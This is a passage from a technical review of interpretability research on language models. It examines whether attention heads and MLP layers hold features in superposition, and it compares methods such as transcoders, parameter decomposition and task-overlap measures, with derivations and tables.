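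The researchers inspected the ten entries with the highest shares for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles, but acknowledged that looking at so few entries could hide a common theme. They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. A head in the eleventh layer both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps complete the random-looking ends of web addresses. Removing this head did more damage on both tasks than removing any of the other 11 heads in that layer.

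This is good evidence that single heads often have several roles, but it does not establish that those roles are spread across several heads. A head that doesn't fit a single description may still be easy to describe with two.

The same study found that two attention heads in the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small perform related but different operations, although they look like duplicates. Both are *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Their dictionary entries suggested that they differ in how much repeated text they need, and the researchers tested this on natural examples where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before. When they changed the text so that only the last token matched, one head's average attention to the expected place fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's remained at 0.43. Without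 this test, one might have counted the heads as two copies of one operation, or as one operation spread over two heads.

### What combining heads gains

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues tested more directly whether operations are spread across attention heads. They trained *multitoken transcoders*, which predict the output of an attention layer from its input across a whole text. An encoder computes how active each feature is at every token. The transcoder then moves this activity between positions using the attention patterns of the original heads, and a decoder turns it into an output vector. In an 18-layer model, they used transcoders with 100,000 features.

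What connects a feature to the heads is its *head loading vector*, which has one number *cₕ* for each head *h*. If *a*(*xⱼ*) is the feature's activity at token *j*, the amount that arrives at position *i* is

Σⱼ (Σₕ *cₕ* *Aʰᵢⱼ*) *a*(*xⱼ*)

where *Aʰᵢⱼ* is the attention that head *h* gives from *i* to *j*. A feature that uses two heads equally has two equal numbers and zeros elsewhere. The numbers can also be negative, which allows the transcoder to subtract one head's pattern from another's.

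Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mostly on known induction heads, and many had almost identical loading vectors.

For comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, these usually needed two to four times as many active features. They also more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and asked readers to treat all their findings as preliminary.

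The comparison supports the idea that operations are spread across heads, but it does not show that there are more operations than heads. In the layer where three operations use four heads each, a single-head transcoder might need four features for every operation, so it too would seem up to four times worse. Some operations also need several heads simply because attention weights cannot be negative. A likely example, which the researchers often saw, is features that respond positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

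The 100,000 features are not a count of operations either, because each writes in a single direction and broad operations such as copying are split among many of them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reassemble these operations by grouping features with similar loading vectors. They expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, group sizes followed a smooth power law whether they asked for few groups or very many, so nothing in the data indicated how many operations the layer performs.

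Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether attention representations are spread across layers. They trained sparse autoencoders separately and jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers.

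A simpler explanation is possible. Value vectors are projections of the residual stream, and much of the information in the stream at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10. If the stream records that a text is in French, both layers' value vectors can reflect it. Two separate autoencoders would then need two active features in total, while a joint one would need only one. This alone would halve the number of active features, even if the heads in the two layers used the information for unrelated purposes. The experiment also cannot show whether operations extend across heads within one layer, because the single-layer autoencoders already cover all the heads in their layer.

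### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

He and colleagues provide a direct estimate of how many operations are spread. In their replacement layer of many small heads, a method called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, the activation of a small head at position *i* is

*zᵢ* = Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*

where *vⱼ* is the number it reads from token *j*. At each position only the small heads with the largest activations contribute. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 in each layer, with 64 active per token. Groups of 64 share their query and key weights, so there are 96 different attention patterns. Language models' descriptions of the small heads scored about as well as those of sparse autoencoder features.

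To trace a small head's origin, He and colleagues express its output as a combination of the original heads' outputs and count how many original heads are needed to account for more than 90% of it. The paper's main text reports that about 25% of the small heads are spread over several original heads. The appendix it refers to gives a higher figure for Pythia, where about half the small heads come from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The appendix's figure also depends on the cut-off, since a small head that draws 88% of its output from one original head and 12% from another counts as spread over two.

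One small learned head predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer, both of which perform induction in general. This could equally reflect superposition or two heads that do overlapping work, as in GPT-2.

The method also allows a comparison similar to the one made with single-head transcoders. When He and colleagues kept the original heads' query and key weights fixed, so that the small heads had to use existing attention patterns, 12.4% of the output's variance was left unexplained. When training could change those weights, the figure was 11.2% to 11.3%, so new patterns helped only a little. The size of this effect can't be compared with Jermyn and colleagues' factor of two to four, which is on a different scale.

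Replacing 12 heads with 6,000 small ones does not show that the layer performs 6,000 operations, because He and colleagues chose the number in advance and most of the small heads turned out to be inactive. Each original head can also write in 64 independent directions, so 12 heads have room for 768 one-directional units whose directions don't overlap.

An active unit may carry out only part of an operation. In Llama-3.1-8B, three small heads read the first number in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The heads could count as three operations or as a single operation that fetches the number. The same question of what counts as a separate operation arises for Bushnaq and colleagues' weight components, which typically span several heads.

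### The search for a confirmed example

Some heads in language models appear to have one clear role. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to examine an induction head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes instead of repeated tokens. It attends from the second part of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, just as an ordinary induction head copies a token.

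The head that helps with multiple-choice questions is harder to classify. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text are multiple-choice questions. It seems to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant, in sentiment classification and dialogue as well as in multiple choice. But different features are active in each setting, and the query feature for multiple choice never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. One could describe this as a single general operation or as many specific ones built on the same template. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one role, but they are not fully convinced because they have no precise description to test against every example.

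Neither head rules out superposition, because other heads may contribute to the same operations. But when HeadVis appeared in May 2026, its developers had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of an operation spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues, in a paper with several of the same authors, had been less cautious a year earlier, reporting significant evidence of attention superposition. The two statements are compatible because the earlier evidence compares how efficiently whole dictionaries describe a layer, which can suggest that operations are spread across heads without identifying a particular operation that must be.

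Luger and colleagues say that a behavior that makes no sense in any single head, but becomes clear when researchers view a few heads together, would convince them that operations are spread across heads. This would be the closest counterpart to the three neurons that jointly identify "social security". They would also be convinced by an operation hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. A group of heads that jointly track line breaks does not qualify, because each head is understandable by itself.

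Such an example would confirm that operations are spread across heads, but not that a layer performs more operations than it has heads. Showing the second would also require a way to count operations that does not depend on dictionary size or the number of directions each unit may use. Of the models discussed here, only the toy model with five predefined operations and two heads clearly meets both parts of the definition, because its designers fixed both numbers.

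## What do attention and MLP weights show when measured the same way?

Researchers have mostly studied mixing in MLP layers and in attention layers with different methods, so differences in the findings may come from the methods. A fair comparison needs a single measure that works for both kinds of weights. The overlap between the columns of a weight matrix depends heavily on the shape of the matrix, which complicates using it as that measure.

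### How shape alone creates a difference

The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, so its output matrix has 3,072 columns, each the output vector of one neuron. Each attention layer has six heads of 128 dimensions, so its output matrix has only 768 columns. We can compare the two kinds of matrix by averaging the squared cosine over all pairs of columns in each matrix.

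This average has a minimum that depends only on the number of columns, *n*, and the number of dimensions, *m*. The eigenvalues of the columns' Gram matrix add up to *n*, and at most *m* of them are not zero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when *m* eigenvalues all equal *n*/*m*. That gives *n*²/*m*. Subtracting the *n* diagonal entries and dividing by the *n*(*n* − 1) others leaves the square of the Welch–Rankin bound:

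(*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

For the MLP matrix, the minimum is about 0.00098. For the attention matrix it is zero, because 768 columns can all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. Random columns would average 1/768, or about 0.0013, in both matrices, so the MLP matrix can be at most a quarter below the random level. Values of 0.0010 for the MLP and 0.0002 for attention would look like much heavier mixing in the MLP, even though its columns would be spread almost as evenly as possible. The number of features per dimension is no better a measure, because with unit-length columns it is 4 for the MLP and 1 for attention regardless of what the layers represent.

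The attention columns also depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside each head. One can always choose a head's value coordinates so that its 128 output columns are exactly perpendicular, without changing what the head does.

Comparing whole heads avoids this problem, but the shape of their matrices affects this comparison too. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the similarity between the parts of the stream that two heads read from or write to, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two random matrices of this size, they calculate an expected similarity of 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or about 0.143. For two single neurons, the same measure reduces to their squared cosine, which averages 0.0013 for random directions. Two unrelated heads therefore score about a hundred times as high as two unrelated neurons.

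*Beyond Components* (2025) splits both attention and MLP weights into pairs of singular vectors, each with a strength called a singular value. It does this for the combined QK and OV matrices of each head and for the input and output matrices of each MLP. Combining the head matrices removes the dependence on head coordinates. But because singular vectors are perpendicular, each matrix in this model has at most 768 pairs, so the method cannot reveal more features than dimensions. It also suits attention better than MLPs, because the nonlinearity between an MLP's two matrices acts on neurons, not on singular directions.

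### Splitting weights by what the model needs

Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method that allows overlapping directions, called *adversarial parameter decomposition*. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, or *subcomponents*:

*W* ≈ Σ *u_c* *v_c*ᵀ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that reads the input along one direction, *v_c*, and writes along one direction, *u_c*. There can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the directions may overlap. An extra term holds whatever part of the weight matrix the sum of the subcomponents leaves out.

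The aim is for the model to need only a few subcomponents on any given token. A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives each subcomponent a *causal importance*, *g*, between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and a value of 0 means that removing it should make no difference. To test these values, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by

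*g* + (1 − *g*) · *r*

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be at any strength. The model's predictions should hardly change whatever the values of *r*. During training, the researchers try random values and also run an adversarial search for values that do as much damage as possible.

Removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once is too weak a test, because two of them may have effects on the output that cancel out. Removing both would then change nothing, but removing only one would change the output, so the model's computation depends on both. The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that merely memorises answers. Such a decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text when everything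 else is off. But the output would be wrong if the subcomponents for other texts were partly on.

Training also penalises total causal importance, which keeps the number of subcomponents in use small. A second penalty discourages subcomponents from combining unrelated jobs. In simplified form, this penalty is *s* · log₂(1 + *s*) for a subcomponent that the model needs at *s* positions. One subcomponent that does two jobs at two positions each has a penalty of 4 · log₂ 5, or about 9.3. Two separate subcomponents have penalties of 2 · log₂ 3 each, or about 6.3 in total, so separating the jobs lowers the penalty.

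This method largely avoids the problem of arbitrary head coordinates. Changing a head's value coordinates by a matrix *R* turns the head's part of each value subcomponent from *uv*ᵀ into (*Ru*)*v*ᵀ. It still reads the same direction and has the same effect on the output, so the old decomposition is still valid, with the same number of subcomponents.

The number of subcomponents in use also does not simply follow the number provided. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 became active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The stable subcomponent count removes one obstacle to counting operations in attention, but another remains because an operation that involves several directions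 still needs several rank-one pieces.

### How many pieces each layer uses

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. The researchers decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, starting with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 had an average causal importance above one in a million. About 205 of them, or 2.1%, had non-zero importance at a typical token position.

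The second of the four blocks, which Bushnaq and colleagues call layer 1, allows the most detailed comparison. It has 848 subcomponents in use, 386 of them in attention:

| Weights in layer 1 | Available subcomponents | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 512 | 15 |
| Key | 512 | 48 |
| Value | 1,024 | 226 |
| Attention output | 1,024 | 97 |
| MLP input and output together | 6,656 | 462 |

On average, MLP matrices use more subcomponents than attention matrices, but fewer per weight. An average MLP matrix uses 231 subcomponents and an average attention matrix about 97, but the MLP matrix has four times as many weights. Per million weights, attention uses about 164 subcomponents and the MLP about 98.

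The differences within attention are larger than either of these. The value matrix uses almost as many subcomponents as an average MLP matrix, while the query matrix uses very few. An earlier experiment in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) may explain this. Christensen and Riggs applied a predecessor of the method to a toy model with an induction head, and found that the value matrix in the second layer needed considerably more active subcomponents than the query and key matrices. They think this is because the values have to convey which of 128 possible tokens to repeat, and a single direction is not enough. The queries and keys only have to find the right position.

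Layer 1 may be a poor guide to the rest of the model. The other three layers have 3,709, 1,943 and 3,472 subcomponents in use, about 2.3 to 4.4 times as many as layer 1. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that their decomposition of layer 1 is "somewhat pathological", partly because its MLP shows an unusual amount of interaction. They estimated how strongly each pair of input subcomponents affects the same neurons at the same time. In layer 0, most pairs interacted little, and many of the strong interactions were between related subcomponents or involved a small group that interacted with nearly everything. Strong interactions were much more common in layer 1. The researchers stress that the measure is crude, and it does not establish whether these interactions affect the output.

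### What a count below the number of dimensions means

All six matrices in layer 1 have a maximum rank of 768. Each attention matrix uses far fewer subcomponents than that, as do the two MLP matrices on average. The 15 read directions in the query matrix, for example, could all be perpendicular, so a lack of dimensions doesn't force them to overlap. They may still overlap for other reasons.

A full-rank matrix cannot be the sum of 15 rank-one pieces. The remaining weights are in subcomponents that are almost never causally important, or in the leftover term. The low count therefore suggests that the model needs only a small part of the query matrix, not that the matrix itself is simple.

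Subcomponents can overlap inside a single head even when the whole matrix has enough dimensions to keep them perpendicular. The value matrix combines the values of six heads, and its subcomponents typically have weight in several of them. If more than 128 of the 226 subcomponents have weight in the same head, their directions within that head cannot all be perpendicular. The other heads can't always compensate for the resulting interference, because each head has its own attention pattern.

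The researchers gave each query and key matrix only 512 subcomponents to start with, so these matrices could not have exceeded 768, the number of dimensions, and their lower counts are no evidence against superposition. The MLP matrices had no such restriction, and in some layers they probably do exceed 768. Layer 0, for instance, uses 3,709 subcomponents in total. If neither of its MLP matrices exceeded 768, attention would have to use at least 2,173 of these, more than five times as many as it uses in layer 1. A count above 768 would fit with superposition in the MLP, though the totals alone cannot confirm it.

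A low count can also hide mixing, because several operations can add up to a single rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 small circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so the weights of each group add up to a rank-one matrix. Without the second penalty, training does not favor separating the circuits. The researchers added the penalty partly because they saw signs of this problem in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way.

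### An attention pattern that spans several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues found that every query and key subcomponent in layer 1 has weight in more than one head, compared with roughly 25% of the learned units that He and colleagues studied. But weight in several heads is only weak evidence that an operation depends on all of them, so Bushnaq and colleagues examined some subcomponents in detail.

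The clearest case is attention to the previous token. One head in layer 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads also attend to recent tokens. The researchers traced this behaviour to the largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent. The model needs the query subcomponent on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%.

Two subcomponents that are nearly always active can still distinguish near tokens from distant ones because of the model's rotary position encoding. Within one head, their contribution to the attention score at distance τ is proportional to

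*u_q*ᵀ *R*(τ) *u_k*

where *R*(τ) is the rotation for that distance. Each pair of coordinates contributes a wave that rises and falls with distance at its own speed. If the waves all peak at short distances, they add up there and get out of step further away. For these two subcomponents, the score is highest for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones, and this holds in several heads.

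The researchers then removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing the largest one strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other made no visible difference. They got a similar result when they subtracted only this pair's contribution to the attention scores, without changing the weights.

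They call this strong evidence that a single computation is distributed across heads. However, the method might give the same result if the heads worked independently. The query matrix stacks the query weights of all six heads. Suppose five heads each have their own preference for recent tokens, and each reads the same direction *v*, which is present at every token. Their weights are *u*₁*v*ᵀ, *u*₂*v*ᵀ and so on, which stack into a single rank-one matrix. The penalty on causal importance then favours one subcomponent over five, and removing it disables all five heads. In an online discussion of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in a layer if all were used at every position.

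The information the heads move from the previous token is also consistent with both explanations. The parts of the stream that different heads read from are about as similar to each other as they would be for random matrices, or slightly less so. The parts they write to are about as similar or slightly more so. The heads therefore seem to carry mostly different information, possibly because a single head can read only 128 dimensions and several together can bring over more of the previous token's content. One could describe this as one large operation that needs several heads, or as several smaller operations with the same attention pattern. Each head's attention to recent tokens also makes sense by itself, so the example does not meet Luger and colleagues' condition that the behaviour make sense only when several heads are viewed together.

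The same query subcomponent also combines with another key subcomponent, which the model needs on 16% of tokens, to direct attention to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. One head can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while most of the others attend only a short distance back.

A third behaviour depends much more on the text and involves fewer heads. A query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and two key subcomponents respond to "it" and "there". Together they help the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there seems", though they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Nearly all of the query subcomponent's weight is in two heads, and its match with the key subcomponents is stronger in one of them. If operations that run only occasionally are usually this concentrated, the wide spread of the previous-token behaviour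 may be the exception.

These examples show that heads in this layer share and combine several behaviours. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for a layer that performs more operations than it has heads, and the examples do not show that this layer does so.

### Following a prediction through both kinds of layer

Because the decomposition treats attention and MLP weights alike, researchers can trace a prediction through both. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with 59% probability. Bushnaq and colleagues used the adversarial test to search for the subcomponents that matter for this prediction and found 150. Of the two strongest contributions to "her", one came from an attention layer, which moved information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other came from an MLP layer, which responded to the verb and made pronouns more likely.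 Removing one attention output subcomponent changed the model's top prediction to "his".

When they repeated the search without the adversarial test, only six subcomponents remained. With everything else removed, these six predicted "her" with a probability of 90%, higher than the full model's. But when an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six are enough to produce the answer, but the model's actual computation involves many more. The researchers suspect that most methods for finding small circuits in language models have this weakness, so it may also affect results that explain how a model does a task using a small number of neurons.

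The subcomponents are not always less mixed than neurons. One in the first MLP layer that helps carry the information about gender responds to female names and other text about women, but also to various unrelated contexts, many of them scientific. When a language model had to pick out the one text that did not activate a unit from a group of texts that otherwise did, it did about equally well for subcomponents and the features of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored very low causal importances.

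Other subcomponents are specific enough for simple edits. One in the third MLP layer responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. The researchers changed its write direction to promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects than the edit. The researchers chose this example because it looked promising, so it does not indicate how often such edits would work.

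### How reliable the decomposition is

The decomposition loses a good deal of the model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues express the loss as the share of the original training compute that would produce an equally good model:

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction error | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
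| Only those with some causal importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These figures are less poor than they may seem. The researchers compare them with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4. But the figures do mean that the subcomponents the method marks as important leave out much of what the model has learned, possibly including rare or heavily mixed features.

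The decomposition also fails under a long adversarial search that changes only subcomponents the method classifies as unimportant. The KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives about 67.

Some of this fragility is expected if the model uses superposition. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add a small error of +0.01 or −0.01 to an output. The errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.3. An adversary that removes every circuit with a negative error leaves about 500 positive errors, which add up to 5. Removing circuits can therefore change the prediction even when they play no useful part in it. To limit this effect, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same choices across many texts when they evaluate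 the decomposition. They do not know how robust a correct decomposition should be, so they cannot tell from the test how much of the failure comes from interference and how much from errors in the method.

Repeating the decomposition from different random starting points gives only moderately similar results. When the researchers matched each direction with the closest one from another run, the average cosine was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was only 0.28. Ordinary transcoders reached about 0.8. The researchers suggest there may be many equally valid ways to split the weights. If so, the number of subcomponents may be more meaningful than the overlap between particular ones, but the researchers did not report how much the counts for individual matrices vary between runs.

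All these results come from one small model. They show that researchers can apply the same measure to attention and MLP weights, but they are too limited to establish which kind of layer mixes features more.

### When attention gives features their own directions

A separate line of work asks how attention affects the features it uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examine the singular vectors of a head's combined QK matrix. The decomposition turns the score between a query token *r* and a key token *s* into a sum:

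score = Σₖ *σₖ* (*r* · *uₖ*)(*vₖ* · *s*)

Each term is the product of the query token's component along *uₖ*, the key token's component along *vₖ*, and a strength *σₖ*. If the head responds to a particular feature in the query and another in the key, the simplest arrangement is for one pair of singular vectors to match those two features. Several earlier studies assumed this without explaining why it should happen.

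Franco and colleagues tested the idea by adding an attention head to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. The network still has to reconstruct its list of features, but the loss now also depends on whether the head attends to tokens that contain particular pairs of features.

Without an attention head, the network represented 20 features in ten dimensions as ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, as in the original work. The researchers then trained the network with a head that had to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. The head's QK matrix developed one large singular value, and its singular vectors lined up with the two chosen features. These two features also became perpendicular to all the others.

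The same happened when the head had to respond to 20 pairs at once, some more strongly than others, in a network with 100 features in 50 dimensions. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the required strengths. In a smaller example with four pairs, the most important pairs lined up first. The singular vectors seemed to move towards the features, and the features then shifted to match them more closely.

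The two tasks explain this outcome. The attention task favours a QK matrix that gives a high score to the right pair of features and low scores to others, which pulls the singular vectors towards that pair. The reconstruction task penalises interference, which pushes the features apart. Franco and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the singular vectors align exactly with the features if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximately if their interference is small enough. They also prove that if the QK matrix is fixed and interference is penalised, the best arrangement makes the features perpendicular.

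Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't check the alignment directly, but they can test a prediction that follows from it. A token usually contains only a few of the features that a head responds to, so if the alignment holds, only a few terms of the sum should account for most of the attention score. Franco and colleagues call this *sparse attention decomposition* and found evidence of it in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. A few terms could also dominate because the head has only a few large singular values or because most activations point in similar directions.

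If the explanation is right, attention can reduce interference between the features it uses most, but this leaves less room for other features. In the toy network, which has 100 features and 50 dimensions, giving 40 features a dimension each leaves ten dimensions for the other 60. That is six features per dimension if the network represents them all, compared with two if all 100 shared the dimensions equally. MLP layers read the same residual stream, so separating the features attention uses most could mean more interference for an MLP that uses the remaining ones.

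The experiments cover only heads that detect fewer feature pairs than they have dimensions. The 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in layer 1 of Bushnaq and colleagues' model would fit this description, since each head there has 128 dimensions. A head that detects more pairs than it has dimensions cannot represent each pair with its own singular vectors, so one would expect superposition within such a head.

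Having many heads creates a similar limit. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads with 64 dimensions each, so their QK matrices have up to 9,216 singular vectors on the query side alone, while the residual stream has only 768 dimensions. If every head used all of its singular vectors, many heads would have to detect the same features, or the features of different heads would have to overlap.

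## Do different tasks use the same neurons and heads?

A simpler way to compare attention and MLP layers is to identify the units a model relies on for each task and count how many the tasks share. This doesn't require decomposing the weights, and researchers have applied it to models hundreds of times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The results seem to conflict. In one study, tasks share attention units about three times as much as MLP neurons, but in two others, they mostly share MLPs.

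### Scoring units and comparing sets

Researchers run the model on examples of each task and give every unit a score. They keep the highest-scoring units for each task, often the top few per cent, and compare the sets. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of units in all the sets divided by the number in at least one.

The score can be a unit's average activation size, its contribution to the layer's output, how much more active it is on one task than on others, or how much the model's answer changes when the unit is removed. The choice of score affects the overlap between tasks. If the score is average activation size, a neuron that is always highly active ranks near the top for every task.

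Some overlap occurs by chance. Suppose each set contains a share *p* of all units, picked at random. On average, two such sets have a share *p*² in common, and a share 2*p* − *p*² is in at least one of them. The expected overlap is therefore about

*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

For three sets, the same reasoning gives *p*³ / (1 − (1 − *p*)³), or *p*² / (3 − 3*p* + *p*²).

| Units kept for each task | Chance overlap, two tasks | Chance overlap, three tasks |
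|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.08 |

A Jaccard overlap of 0.25 between two tasks' sets of units is fifty times the chance level if each set holds 1% of the units, but equal to the chance level if each holds 40%. It also helps to measure the overlap between sets found from different examples of the same task. If two halves of the mathematics examples produce sets with an overlap of only 0.3, an overlap of 0.25 between mathematics and code is nearly as high as one could expect.

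Both checks matter for *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026), which aims to run language models on small devices by loading only the MLP neurons a task needs. The researchers ranked the neurons of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by activation size on question answering, summarisation and translation, and kept the top 40% in each layer. In one comparison, pairs of tasks overlapped by 68% to 72%, which they attribute to a core of general-purpose neurons. In another, the overlap was only 24% to 26%, which they take as evidence that each task also has neurons of its own.

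They give no formula with these percentages, and there are at least three possibilities:

| Shared neurons as a percentage of | Expected by chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in either task's set (Jaccard) | 25% | 100% |
| Neurons in one task's set | 40% | 100% |
| All neurons in the layer | 16% | 40% |

If the figures are Jaccard overlaps, 24% to 26% is what random sets would produce. The same range is below chance under the second definition and above chance under the third. None of the three definitions reconciles this range with the 68% to 72%, because Kabakibo and colleagues describe both results as the overlap between each task's top 40%. The lower figure is therefore poor evidence for task-specific neurons.

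Sets from different groups of ten prompts for the same task overlapped by 59% to 70%, which is no higher than the 68% to 72% overlap between different tasks. However, the between-task figures used 100 prompts per task, and a ranking based on ten is noisier, so the real overlap within a task may be greater.

### Attention channels and MLP neurons

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer directly. Their method, RACE, measures how far each unit's contribution points in the same direction as the layer's total output. It ranks units by a cautious estimate of the average over many tokens, so a unit that contributes a lot on only a few tokens ranks lower. They ranked the units in every layer separately on mathematics problems, Python problems and Wikipedia text, then calculated the overlap of all three sets and averaged it over layers:

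| Units kept in each layer | Attention overlap | MLP overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 | 0.004 |

All these overlaps are far above chance, and they are higher for attention units than for MLP neurons at every level. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention units are substantially more general.

It is not entirely clear which attention units they ranked. The paper defines the units as the channels just before the output weights. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model used for most experiments would have 4,096 of these per layer (32 heads with 128 dimensions each), but the paper lists 2,560, which is the width of the residual stream. If the ranked units were coordinates of the layer's final output, we could learn little about the heads from the result. Even under the stated definition, the overlap depends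 on the choice of coordinates inside each head, which is arbitrary.

The overlap also depends on the size of the sets. Each layer has 2,560 attention channels and 9,728 MLP neurons, so the top 1% is about 26 channels but 97 neurons. Suppose that in each layer, 13 channels and 13 neurons are in the top 1% for every kind of text, and that the three sets share no other units. The overlap would be 13/(3 × 26 − 2 × 13) = 0.25 in attention and 13/(3 × 97 − 2 × 13) = 0.05 in the MLP. The same number of shared units gives an overlap five times as high in attention because fewer units are selected there.

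Such units could have unusually large activations. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite earlier findings that some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. RACE's score grows with a unit's activation, so a unit whose activation is always large will rank highly for every kind of text if it usually points in the same direction as the layer's output.

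A handful of large units could explain the gap when each set contains the top 1% of units, but not when it contains the top 10%. At 10%, each attention set holds 256 channels, so 13 shared channels would give an overlap below 0.02, while the measured overlap is 0.258. To reach that value, a typical layer would need roughly 90 to 130 channels in the top 10% for all three kinds of text. An MLP layer would need roughly 190 to 310 shared neurons to reach its own measured overlap. The MLP therefore has more shared units than attention, although they make up a smaller part of each set.

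A more gradual difference in size could still produce the pattern, because channels that are usually a little larger than others will tend to rank higher on any text. One could test this by comparing each unit's score on one kind of text with its average on the other kinds.

### Whole heads and MLP blocks

The opposite result comes from studies of *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. To find a circuit, researchers pair each example with an altered version that has a different answer, such as a sum with different numbers. They then estimate how much the model's answer would change if one unit's value were replaced with its value from the altered version.

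*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies this approach to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out who received an object, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study selects the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of its examples.

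When the units are whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average, about ten times the chance level for sets of this size. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks share 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks but only 3 of its 672 heads.

The three shared heads seem to have general roles. One puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which probably serves as a default when the head has nothing useful to attend to. Another attends mainly to the informative parts of the prompt, such as the digits in a sum or the names in a story. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, including the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

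Hanna and colleagues also found that tasks mostly share MLPs. They tested whether models handle the form of language separately from its use, as some neuroscientists believe the brain does. Five of their ten tasks concern form, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word. The other five require reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they searched five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for the smallest set of connections between components that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance.

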